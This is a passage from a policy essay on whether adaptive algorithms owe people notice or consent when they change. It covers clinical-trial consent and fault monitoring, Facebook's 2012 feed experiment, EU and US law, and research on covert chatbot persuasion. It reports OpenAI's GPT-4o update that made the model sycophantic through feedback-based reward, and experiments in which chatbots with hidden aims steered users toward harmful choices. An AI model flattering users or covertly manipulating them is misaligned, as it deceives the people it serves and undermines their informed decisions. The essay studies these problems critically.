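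During the consent process, the researchers told patients that an algorithm would vary their treatment within limits set by their own neurologist. Patients could look up these limits in the app at any time, and their doctors could override the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers withheld only the upcoming sequence of random times, so that patients would not anticipate it.

The app did not adapt to patients' responses, so this was not a closed loop. But the same kind of consent could work for a learning algorithm. If a patient accepts any time between seven and nine, her consent covers whichever time the app picks in that range, however it picks. She might still want to know which data the app uses to choose.

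Consent to limits also depends on an accurate description of them. Lehmann and colleagues write in their summary that the app randomized both times and doses, and they emphasized to patients that amounts would vary within safe ranges. But in their technical description, the app varied only the times, with a cap on the daily total.

Some limits are also harder to understand than a two-hour window. Oralytics kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, which could mean an average of anywhere from 28 to 112 prompts over a whole trial.

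### When researchers should ask again

Wong and Hsu (2026), in *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials*, propose that children's families would have to consent again if researchers updated, retrained or replaced the algorithm in a way that meaningfully altered its risks, decisions or use of data, or if they wanted to use the data for something the original consent did not cover. If monitoring showed that the algorithm worked worse for some demographic group, the researchers would have to tell participants in that group and let them choose whether to stay.

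If researchers altered the model, its training data or its decision logic without the board's prior approval, they would have to notify the board within 24 hours and reverse the change. The board would suspend enrollment, review the change and consider whether participants needed to consent again.

A board could approve weekly retraining in advance, so a system like Oralytics would not have to be suspended every Sunday. It is less clear whether its participants should consent again, because that depends on what counts as "meaningfully" altering the algorithm's decisions. A participant's chance of a prompt could rise from 0.2 to 0.8 over a few weeks, giving her four times as many prompts, even if every update followed the approved plan.

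Wong and Hsu do set numerical thresholds for other problems. A performance gap of more than 5% between demographic groups would prompt an expedited review, as would a fall of more than 10% in the algorithm's sensitivity (how reliably it detects a condition) or specificity (how reliably it rules one out). These thresholds suit diagnostic AI systems, whose answers are either right or wrong. They are hard to apply to a decision to send a toothbrushing prompt, because nobody can observe how the same person would have brushed that evening without it.

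Wong and Hsu place learning algorithms without established safety data in their highest risk category, for which they propose a review every three or six months. An Oralytics participant finished in 70 days, so even with reviews every three months, she could have joined and left between two of them.

Wong and Hsu's proposal is conceptual, and they illustrate it with one case, an AI-assisted speech-therapy trial in Taiwan with 100 children aged three to seven. The board's interim review found incomplete or wrongly signed consent forms and inconsistent screening of the children. Families with defective forms had to consent again. The case supports checking paperwork during a trial, but it doesn't show how re-consent would work after an algorithm changed.

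### How much participants should know

Withholding details from participants is hardest to justify, and perhaps most tempting, when the risk to them is greatest. *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 24 experts about studies that use phones and wearable devices to monitor people at risk of suicide. The panel included scientists, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. After a day-long meeting, 21 experts completed a final survey. The organizers counted 70% agreement as consensus and 80% as strong agreement.

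The panel endorsed ten things that researchers should tell participants. Everyone agreed that participants should know whether their answers can trigger a follow-up or intervention, who will see their data, and that they should not rely on the monitoring to keep them alive. The item with the least support, telling participants what risk monitoring and interventions will take place, was endorsed by 16 of the 21 experts (76.2%). That meets the panel's own definition of consensus, but Massachusetts General Hospital's *Consensus Statement*, a summary limited to points of strong agreement, reports no consensus on it.

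Some experts worried that knowing the specifics could undermine efforts to monitor people and intervene when risk is high. Someone who wants to be left alone could, for example, learn which answers trigger a phone call and avoid them. This is plausible, but the unanimous recommendation already carries much of that risk, because a participant who knows that her answers can trigger an intervention has a reason to hide her intentions even if she doesn't know the exact threshold. The panel voted without data on how much difference the specifics make.

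Researchers would also struggle to tell participants fully what would happen, because the panel reached no consensus on how to sort people into levels of risk or on the best intervention for each level. Half the experts favored asking emergency services to check on someone at high risk. Others called this a last resort, and some pointed out that encounters with the police are more dangerous for members of racial and ethnic minorities. The panel did strongly agree that automated messages are enough at low and moderate risk, and that a person should make contact when the risk is high.

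It is hard to find out how much trials usually tell their participants. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, Amara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) for people aged 10 to 25. A minority of the published reports described precautions such as encrypting data or advising participants to delete messages. None discussed whether participants could consent to sharing some kinds of data but not others, such as step counts but not location.

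In the studies they reviewed, Guan and colleagues found little about how researchers explained automated decisions to young users. This gap matters more as the systems become harder to explain. One system predicted phone overuse with a model that it updated daily using data on app use, activity, location and social context. Another used a language model to write a persuasive message whenever the user opened an app on a blocked list. Journal articles seldom reproduce consent forms, so researchers may have told some participants more than the articles report.

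Guan and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which participants receive continuing information about their data and can change what they share during the study. The young people they consulted preferred to opt in to each kind of data. These choices would give different people different interventions and make the results harder to interpret. Guan and colleagues suggest that micro-randomized trials could handle this by treating each person's choices as part of the data.

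### Red, yellow and green

A consent form can warn people that technology may fail, but somebody still has to notice when it does. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes fault monitoring in two US trials, Oralytics and MiWaves. The MiWaves trial tested an app meant to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. It ran in spring 2024 with 122 participants for 30 days each. Like the Oralytics algorithm, the MiWaves algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, but it updated daily instead of weekly.

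Before the trials, the teams listed what could go wrong and ranked each problem by severity.

| Severity | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | It harms participants' experience or the scientific value of the data | Far too many or too few prompts | Staff must act at once |
| Yellow | The algorithm cannot learn or personalize properly | No data on the participant's current context | Engineers get an automatic email, and a fallback usually takes over |
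| Green | Later analysis must take it into account | A crash that affected certain participants | Staff record the time, the people affected and the repair |

A fallback is a procedure fixed in advance that takes over when the system fails. If the Oralytics app could not get a new schedule of prompts, it used the last one it had saved. If the software could not build a proper schedule, it gave every decision point a 0.5 probability of a prompt. If the data for an update were missing or garbled, the algorithm did not learn from them. MiWaves also assigned prompts with probability 0.5 when its algorithm was unavailable, and it kept using the last working version when an update failed.

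The 0.5 rule reflects a judgment that some prompts are better than none. For an Oralytics participant whose probability had fallen to the minimum of 0.2, a fault of this kind would have raised her chance of a prompt to 0.5. The extra prompts would have looked the same as any others. A team more worried about burdening participants could have chosen to send no prompts during a fault.

Both trials had to use their fallbacks. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice, and participants' phones used their saved schedules until engineers restarted it. It lost its connection to its database three times, and the affected participants got non-personalized schedules. The team had not found the cause when it published its account. As more people joined, the algorithm began to request data too often, and another part of the system stopped responding to its requests.

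On the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm didn't receive this information and assigned one participant the treatment meant for another. Engineers fixed the mix-up within a day. The algorithm and its database also crashed twice because the cloud computer ran low on memory. The team added memory and an automatic warning, which went off once before the trial ended. When participants changed time zones and missed a check-in, the system sometimes had no data for them. This affected fewer than 3% of decision points, so the team didn't fix the problem during the trial and excluded those points from learning.

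Staff discovered one of the most serious faults when they noticed on a dashboard that only a few Oralytics participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working properly, but the software that collected its schedules had not waited long enough for them and had sent blank ones to some phones. Engineers fixed the problem on the next business day.

The team classified the blank schedules as a green issue and the MiWaves mix-up as yellow, but the guidelines define a red issue as one that affects what participants receive, and both did. The blank schedules apparently ranked lower because the fault was outside the algorithm, though that would matter little to a participant whose prompts had stopped.

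The most direct safeguard for participants was the check for too many or too few prompts. Oralytics treated it as a red issue if a participant was assigned a prompt at every decision point, or at none, for seven days. MiWaves used tighter limits of more than 80% or less than 20% of decision points, and its software checked them automatically. Trella and colleagues report that neither trial detected such a problem.

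The absence of alerts in MiWaves is less reassuring than it sounds, because the alarm should have gone off occasionally by chance. If each participant had a 0.5 probability of a prompt at each of the 14 weekly decision points, they would get at least 12 prompts or at most two in about 1.3% of weeks, triggering an alert. Over four weeks, 122 participants would trigger about six alerts. The real probabilities varied, and some patterns, such as a low probability every morning and a high one every evening, would make chance alerts rarer. Even so, a team that expected six alerts and saw none would have good reason to test the alarm.

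### What the checks would miss

These checks establish whether the algorithm works as designed. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, call this algorithm fidelity, meaning the algorithm's responsibility to safeguard participants and preserve the scientific value of the data. They limit it to problems that the algorithm controls or causes, and leave wider protections to the rules of the trial. They recognize that too many prompts can burden participants and lead to habituation and dropout, but the safeguard counts prompts, so it cannot detect whether someone welcomes ten prompts a week or dreads them.

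The checks also can't show that what the algorithm has learned is true. Trella and colleagues write that researchers can validate this kind of algorithm only after the trial. For that purpose, Oralytics kept a decision log of the data the algorithm had about the participant, the action it chose, the probability of that choice, and the random seeds and code versions needed to reproduce it. During the trial, no alert would have caught the chance pattern in morning brushing described earlier, because the software was processing its data as designed.

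A badly chosen goal would also go unnoticed. The MiWaves algorithm received a reward from 0 to 3 depending on how much a participant engaged with the app and its suggestions. The team assumed that people who engaged more would use less cannabis. If that assumption were wrong, the algorithm could learn to increase app use without reducing cannabis use, and every indicator on the dashboard would look normal.

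Researchers can find some of these problems only by asking participants. In the Parkinson's trial, a coordinator phoned every patient each week to ask how they were and whether they had side effects. The suicide panel could not agree on whether monitoring studies need an independent safety board. About a fifth of the experts wanted one for every study, nearly half wanted one only for studies that recruit people because they are at high risk, and the rest did not want one for any study.

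The Swiss meal-logging trial has no data monitoring committee, because the researchers consider reminders a low-risk intervention. A two-week pilot with ten people raised no major concerns. Participants in the main trial fill out a questionnaire about how disruptive they found the reminders, but only at a final visit after the four weeks end. They are free to withdraw, but someone who does so in the first week because she finds the reminders unbearable may never receive the questionnaire.

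## What notice or consent do commercial products owe?

In the United States, a company can usually test reminders on its own customers without the approval a federally funded university team would need, because the Common Rule doesn't cover research the company pays for itself. The law treats the test as a change to a product. Customers can stop using the product, and other laws forbid the company to deceive them, but no committee reviews the plan beforehand.

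Companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare how the groups behave. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users to consent to these tests, and that users rarely know about them. The risk is usually minimal, because most tests compare messages or layouts. For sensitive topics, the paper suggests that health researchers use their own website, where they can ask for consent first or explain the experiment afterwards.

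### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that shows posts from friends. The experiment, published as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), tested whether people who saw fewer emotional posts would write differently themselves. Kramer worked at Facebook and the other two at Cornell University.

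Facebook's News Feed already filtered posts, because friends write more than anyone can read. In one experiment, the software hid some posts that contained a positive word, and in a parallel experiment it hid some that contained a negative word. Each time a user viewed the feed, a post with such a word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. A hidden post might appear at the next viewing, and it stayed on the friend's own page throughout.

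Each experiment had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The experiments needed separate control groups because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. Someone who lost a tenth of her positive posts lost 4.68% of her feed, so the fair comparison was with someone who lost a random 4.68% of all posts.

The software then counted the emotional words in people's posts. The changes below are percentage-point differences from the control group in the share of a person's words that were emotional.

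| Posts hidden | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest of these effects was one fewer positive word per thousand. Posts averaged about 40 words, so a person would have to write about 25 of them to use one fewer positive word. The effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which only a very large sample could distinguish from chance. Word counts also measure what people express, and someone may write less cheerfully after seeing gloomy posts without feeling any worse. However, a tiny average effect doesn't rule out a larger effect on a few people, such as those who were already depressed.

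Hiding positive posts had a bigger effect on how much people wrote, which fell by 3.3%. That result was more relevant to Facebook's own interests. Kramer and colleagues describe the experiment as one of the company's regular tests of its ranking algorithm, in this case of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

### Whether accepting the terms counts as consent

Nobody asked the 689,003 people to take part. Kramer and colleagues argued that these users had already agreed, because everyone accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". They reasoned that software had counted the words, so no researcher read anyone's posts. That addresses privacy but not the intervention, because users who let Facebook analyze what they write haven't thereby agreed to let it change what they read to see whether their writing becomes sadder.

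Facebook's policy was a weak basis even for the analysis. As Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes in 2014, the company added research to the policy's list of uses in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Users didn't know about the experiment, so they had no way to leave it except to stop using the News Feed.

Defenders of the experiment have better arguments than an appeal to the policy. Facebook changed its ranking all the time and every version hid some posts, so there was no neutral feed for the experiment to depart from. The risk to most people was also small. A review board might well have waived consent on those grounds, but it would also have had to consider whether Facebook should tell people afterwards.

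No board made that judgment. Cornell's board decided the project fell outside its program because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. But the paper credits all three researchers with designing the study, and only Kramer with performing it. The two Cornell researchers could therefore help plan an experiment on people without university review, as long as the company ran it.

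After a public outcry, PNAS, which had published the paper, added a formal warning in July 2014. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma wrote that the journal requires authors to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to do so when it collected the data. He called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out, but he did not retract the paper.

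Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* reports that several companies responded to the backlash by ending their experiments with academics. If the companies kept testing their products privately, the public would have learned less about the tests and been no freer to refuse them.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

Some researchers think the outcry reflected a more general dislike of experiments. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that he prints it on every doctor's badge, some that he hangs it as a poster in every treatment room, and others that he assigns patients at random to one or the other to see which works better. On a five-point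 scale of appropriateness, the badge averaged 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

The same pattern appeared in most of the other scenarios, including genetic testing and retirement plans, though not for a basic income. In four studies where the team coded people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read that the director had simply imposed a policy made this complaint, although he hadn't asked anyone in that case either.

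*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) argued that averaging alone can make an experiment look more objectionable than either policy it tests. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30% of them, but an experiment that serves one or the other at random is objectionable to 60%. The experiment should therefore be compared with the option each person likes least. In the original studies each person had rated only one policy, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people, using new data to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. Across seven scenarios, the average rating was then 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the worst policies. They thought the remaining two scenarios, both medical, were confounded. In the hospital story, for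 example, only the experiment shows the director withholding a safety measure that he could have used.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical point by asking 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In every scenario but self-driving cars, one of five, people on average rated the experiment below their own least-preferred policy. About a quarter of participants objected to an experiment but to neither policy. Still, 37% ranked the experiment best of the three choices, while 44% ranked it worst.

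Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes a later team's challenge to the finding. The team reproduced the aversion when it repeated an original study, but concluded from six altered versions that the effect does not generalize. Defenders of the finding replied that the altered versions changed several things at once.

The evidence supports a real but uneven aversion to experiments, strongest in some medical scenarios. That aversion is a poor excuse for corporate secrecy. Meyer and colleagues point out that imposing a policy on everyone respects people's autonomy no more than randomizing it does. Their point could justify more notice of ordinary product changes as easily as less notice of experiments. People may complain about consent mainly when the word "experiment" reminds them of it, and a product that adjusts itself silently doesn't remind them.

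### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Most of the people who received the update were not part of a formal experiment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

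OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

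Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favored agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the withdrawal, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The Fitbit algorithm had a similar weakness because its reward covered only the 24 hours after a nudge.

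This was a slow closed loop. Users responded to answers, OpenAI used their responses in training, and everyone received the resulting model, including people who had never pressed either button. In terms of the four levels, the new signal changed the goal the system was trained to pursue.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users, and both looked good. But the A/B test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These captured much the same thing as the new training signal, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on the test. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

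The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

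OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality and deception as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain their known limitations.

In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a simple change log and a way to defer or decline an update. Another complained that a Twitter post was not sufficient notice. OpenAI's promises cover the change log but not the option to decline an update. It offered other forms of control, such as a choice of default personalities, which let users ask for different behavior but not keep the model they had.

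### The EU's AI Act

A smaller change makes it easier to see what the law would have required. Suppose a company sells subscriptions to the home sleep agent described earlier, and a customer signs up for reminders that help her sleep. One night the agent replaces a bedtime reminder with one that tells her to take an afternoon walk, and the company doesn't tell her about the change.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the technique meets two conditions. It must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or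 economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025 (Data Protection Report, 2026). A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A reminder to take a walk would almost never cause significant harm, so Article 5 would not require the company to do anything. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, first published in February 2025, discuss a more extreme case, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Hidden influence is therefore not enough to trigger the ban if its effects are good for the person.

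The guidelines, which do not bind courts, are stricter about harmful advice. Their example is a wellbeing chatbot that exploits vulnerable users and leads them to exercise without rest or water. They also state that a system may learn manipulative techniques unintentionally, for instance by gaming human feedback during training. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes something similar, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm and impaired decisions.

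The Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, are easier to trigger. Ropes & Gray counts four, covering interactive AI, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorization, and deepfakes. The Commission published final guidelines on them on July 20, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley describes as a set of targeted amendments, came into force a week later. It postponed some of the Act's deadlines but left most of Article 50 unchanged.

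Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms that the postponement does not cover this duty. A separate rule requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), this rule took effect on August 2 for new systems and on December 2, 2026, for those already on the market.

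Article 50 would require the sleep company to tell its customer that she is dealing with an AI, at the latest when she first interacts with it. The company would probably also have to mark the text of the reminders as AI-generated. If the agent inferred her emotions from her voice, the company would have to tell her that too. Article 50 does not require a second notice when the agent starts behaving differently.

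### Privacy law and changes of purpose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the sleep company because the company uses personal data. It would not apply to a woman who runs the agent on her own data at home, because the law exempts purely personal or household activities.

A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, a contract or its own legitimate interests. Health data need further justification, which for a consumer app usually means explicit consent. That consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

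The customer, however, consents to the use of her data for a stated purpose. If the purpose is to send reminders that help her sleep, a reminder to take an afternoon walk falls within it, and the company can switch to that reminder from another without asking. If the company began using the same data to sell her a mattress, it would have to tell her first and, for health data, normally obtain new consent. A company can't easily avoid this by describing its purpose broadly. In a 2013 opinion under the previous law, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague.

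The GDPR also requires a company to explain its practices when it collects data, and gives people a right of access to the data it holds about them. When a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing a loan, Article 22 restricts the decision and usually entitles them to have a person review it. The company must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so a reminder to go for a walk is too trivial to qualify, even though a long series of reminders might affect someone's life more than one refused loan would.

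The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a wider Digital Omnibus, separate from the one on AI. These amendments were still a proposal in late November, when Duball (2026) reported on them in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

### Feeds, interfaces and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Facebook's experiment would be subject to more rules in Europe today than it was in 2012. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms of service the main parameters of their recommender systems, meaning the criteria that matter most in deciding what a person sees, and why. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. But a platform could argue that hiding some emotional posts for a week is not a main parameter,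 and the Act does not require it to tell the affected users individually.

These duties would not apply to the sleep agent, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, and the agent writes to one person. Article 25, which bans manipulative interfaces, also applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that EU consumer and privacy law already cover.

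On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed to close that gap, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid traders from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behavior. The Commission could add new patterns to a blacklist without a new law, and in some cross-border cases it could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

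The proposal would also explicitly make continuing to use a service a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. An agent that learned which messages keep a customer from cancelling would then be influencing a decision that consumer law protects, even if she never bought anything else. The afternoon walk would still be lawful, because it doesn't deceive her or affect her spending or her use of the service.

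Other provisions concern "addictive design". Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this term had never before appeared in the operative text of EU legislation. The term also appears in the proposed KIDS Act, on children's safety online. The Digital Fairness Act would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*).

ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, objects that no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe books and television. The definition does look vague, which is a problem for a company that has to decide which features need a switch. But users can have good reason to turn off a feature even if they aren't addicted to it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), by contrast, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*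 that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. An adaptive system makes that work harder, because users can only switch off what they have noticed.

The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal. If they adopt it, companies would have 12 months to comply after it enters into force. Until then, the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive still forbids misleading and aggressive practices.

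### US consumer protection

The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

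Section 5 would not require the sleep company to announce the afternoon walk. The company would be in trouble if it advertised reminders "to help you sleep" while the agent was choosing messages that made people open the app. The same reasoning gives some legal force to OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates, because breaking a public promise may deceive customers. Companies that never make such a promise face less legal risk.

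The FTC has applied the idea to quiet policy changes. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, with renting out customers' data after promising not to, and then revising its privacy policy to cover data it had already collected. The company settled, but the case concerned only data, not changes in how a product treats its users.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act more specifically requires a company to disclose any new category of health data, or any new purpose, and get the consumer's consent before going beyond its published policy. If the policy didn't list heart rate, the company would have to ask a customer before the sleep agent started reading hers. It could still write her a different reminder using the sleep data she had already agreed to share.

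### State laws on chatbots

Several states have passed laws for chatbots that act as companions or offer mental-health support. Most of their rules concern what the chatbot is or how it handles a crisis.

| Law | Main duties | What it would require when reminders change |
|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law, in force since November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help; tell them regularly that they are not talking to a human | Nothing further |
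| California, SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled; publish a suicide-prevention protocol; remind known minors to take breaks | Nothing further |
| Utah, HB 452, in force since May 2025 | Disclose that a mental-health chatbot is AI; limit the sale and sharing of users' data | Bars using what a user types to choose or tailor most advertisements |
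| Illinois, therapy law, in force since August 2025 | Bar AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions by itself | Bars reminders that amount to therapy, whether or not they change |

A sleep agent that only sends notifications would probably fall outside all four. One that chatted with its user each morning and remembered her troubles might count as a companion. It would then have to remind her repeatedly that it was not human, but it would not have to tell her when it changed its approach.

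Utah's limit on advertisements is unusual because it restricts how the system chooses what to show users. A mental-health chatbot may detect that a user is lonely but may not use that information to decide which product to advertise to her. An early version of California's bill would have gone further and required companies to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

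### Approving changes in advance

Medical-device law is the area of law that deals most directly with software that changes after approval. A company normally needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

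Under the FDA's final December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled software, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. An ethics board does something similar when it approves a learning procedure such as Oralytics's in advance.

If the company marketed its sleep agent as a treatment for insomnia, it would probably need the FDA's authorization. A plan for future changes could then cover weekly retraining that shifts a reminder's timing within a tested range. Such a plan would be a poor fit for an agent that writes its own reminders, because the FDA expects it to describe specific changes that the company can test beforehand. The reminder to take an afternoon walk would have to belong to a class of reminders that the company had described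 and shown to be safe.

The FDA approves such a plan on patients' behalf, so nobody has to ask them to consent to each change. The guidance recommends that the company state in the labeling that the device has a plan, and update the labeling as it makes changes, so a patient might learn about a change from the updated label. The statute also lets the FDA require notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan.

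Most wellness apps are not regulated as medical devices, because federal law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The same agent could be a regulated device if the company claims that it treats insomnia, but not if the company claims only that it helps people "sleep better".

The EU's AI Act has a comparable provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules, with those for products such as robot-assisted surgical devices delayed until August 2028.

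### The levels that the law reaches

These rules apply mostly to the wider kinds of adjustment.

| What changes | Rules that can require notice, consent or approval |
|---|---|
| Option chosen under the same rule | None |
| Decision rule | Digital Services Act, for the main parameters of a platform's recommender; FDA, for significant changes to a medical device |
| Options or data | GDPR and Washington's law, for new uses or kinds of health data; FDA, for medical devices |
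| Goal | GDPR and Washington's law, if the purpose of using the data changes; FDA, if a device's intended use changes |

No rule here requires a company to tell a user when the system chooses a different option under the same decision rule. The bans on manipulation and deception still apply to the message, whatever level of change produced it, but they would not prohibit a harmless reminder. This omission is easy to defend when the decision rule is simple and the user knows it. A customer who agreed to a reminder whenever the television is on at 10:30 p.m. does not need a nightly notice explaining whether it was on.

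These laws leave a larger gap at the second level for the sleep agent, which is not an online platform and, as a wellness product, is not a medical device. The agent could rewrite its decision rule every night, and none of these laws would require the company to disclose this. The company also writes the description of the service, and can word it so broadly that a change like the afternoon walk counts only as a new rule.

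## How far can unannounced adjustments move people?

The gap in the law matters most if a system can change what people do without their noticing. Researchers have tested this mainly with chatbots, because a few lines of hidden instructions can give a chatbot a covert aim. Their results range from almost no effect over eight weeks to large shifts within a single conversation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

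The longest of these experiments found the smallest effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The last group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

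Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert chatbot would move someone from the middle to about the 51st percentile, and the open conversation would move them to the 64th.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about how much a covert argument moves the users who encounter it, because an average over the whole group includes anyone who never raised the topic. If the topic came up with only one user in ten, an average of 0.034 would be compatible with a shift of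 0.34 among those users, nearly as much as the open conversation produced.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found much larger effects when people consulted an adviser about a decision. The 233 participants considered either three purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothing store) or three emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work). Each came with four options, one designed to be the best. The three bad options were a nonexistent product, one over budget, and one with a low initial price and a costly subscription for the purchases, and avoidance, venting and self-blame for the emotional problems.

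Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns with one of three advisers built on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the participant's interests. The second had a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points for steering the participant to one specific bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and none for the best. The third had the same rule plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three had access to the participant's personality scores.

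| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
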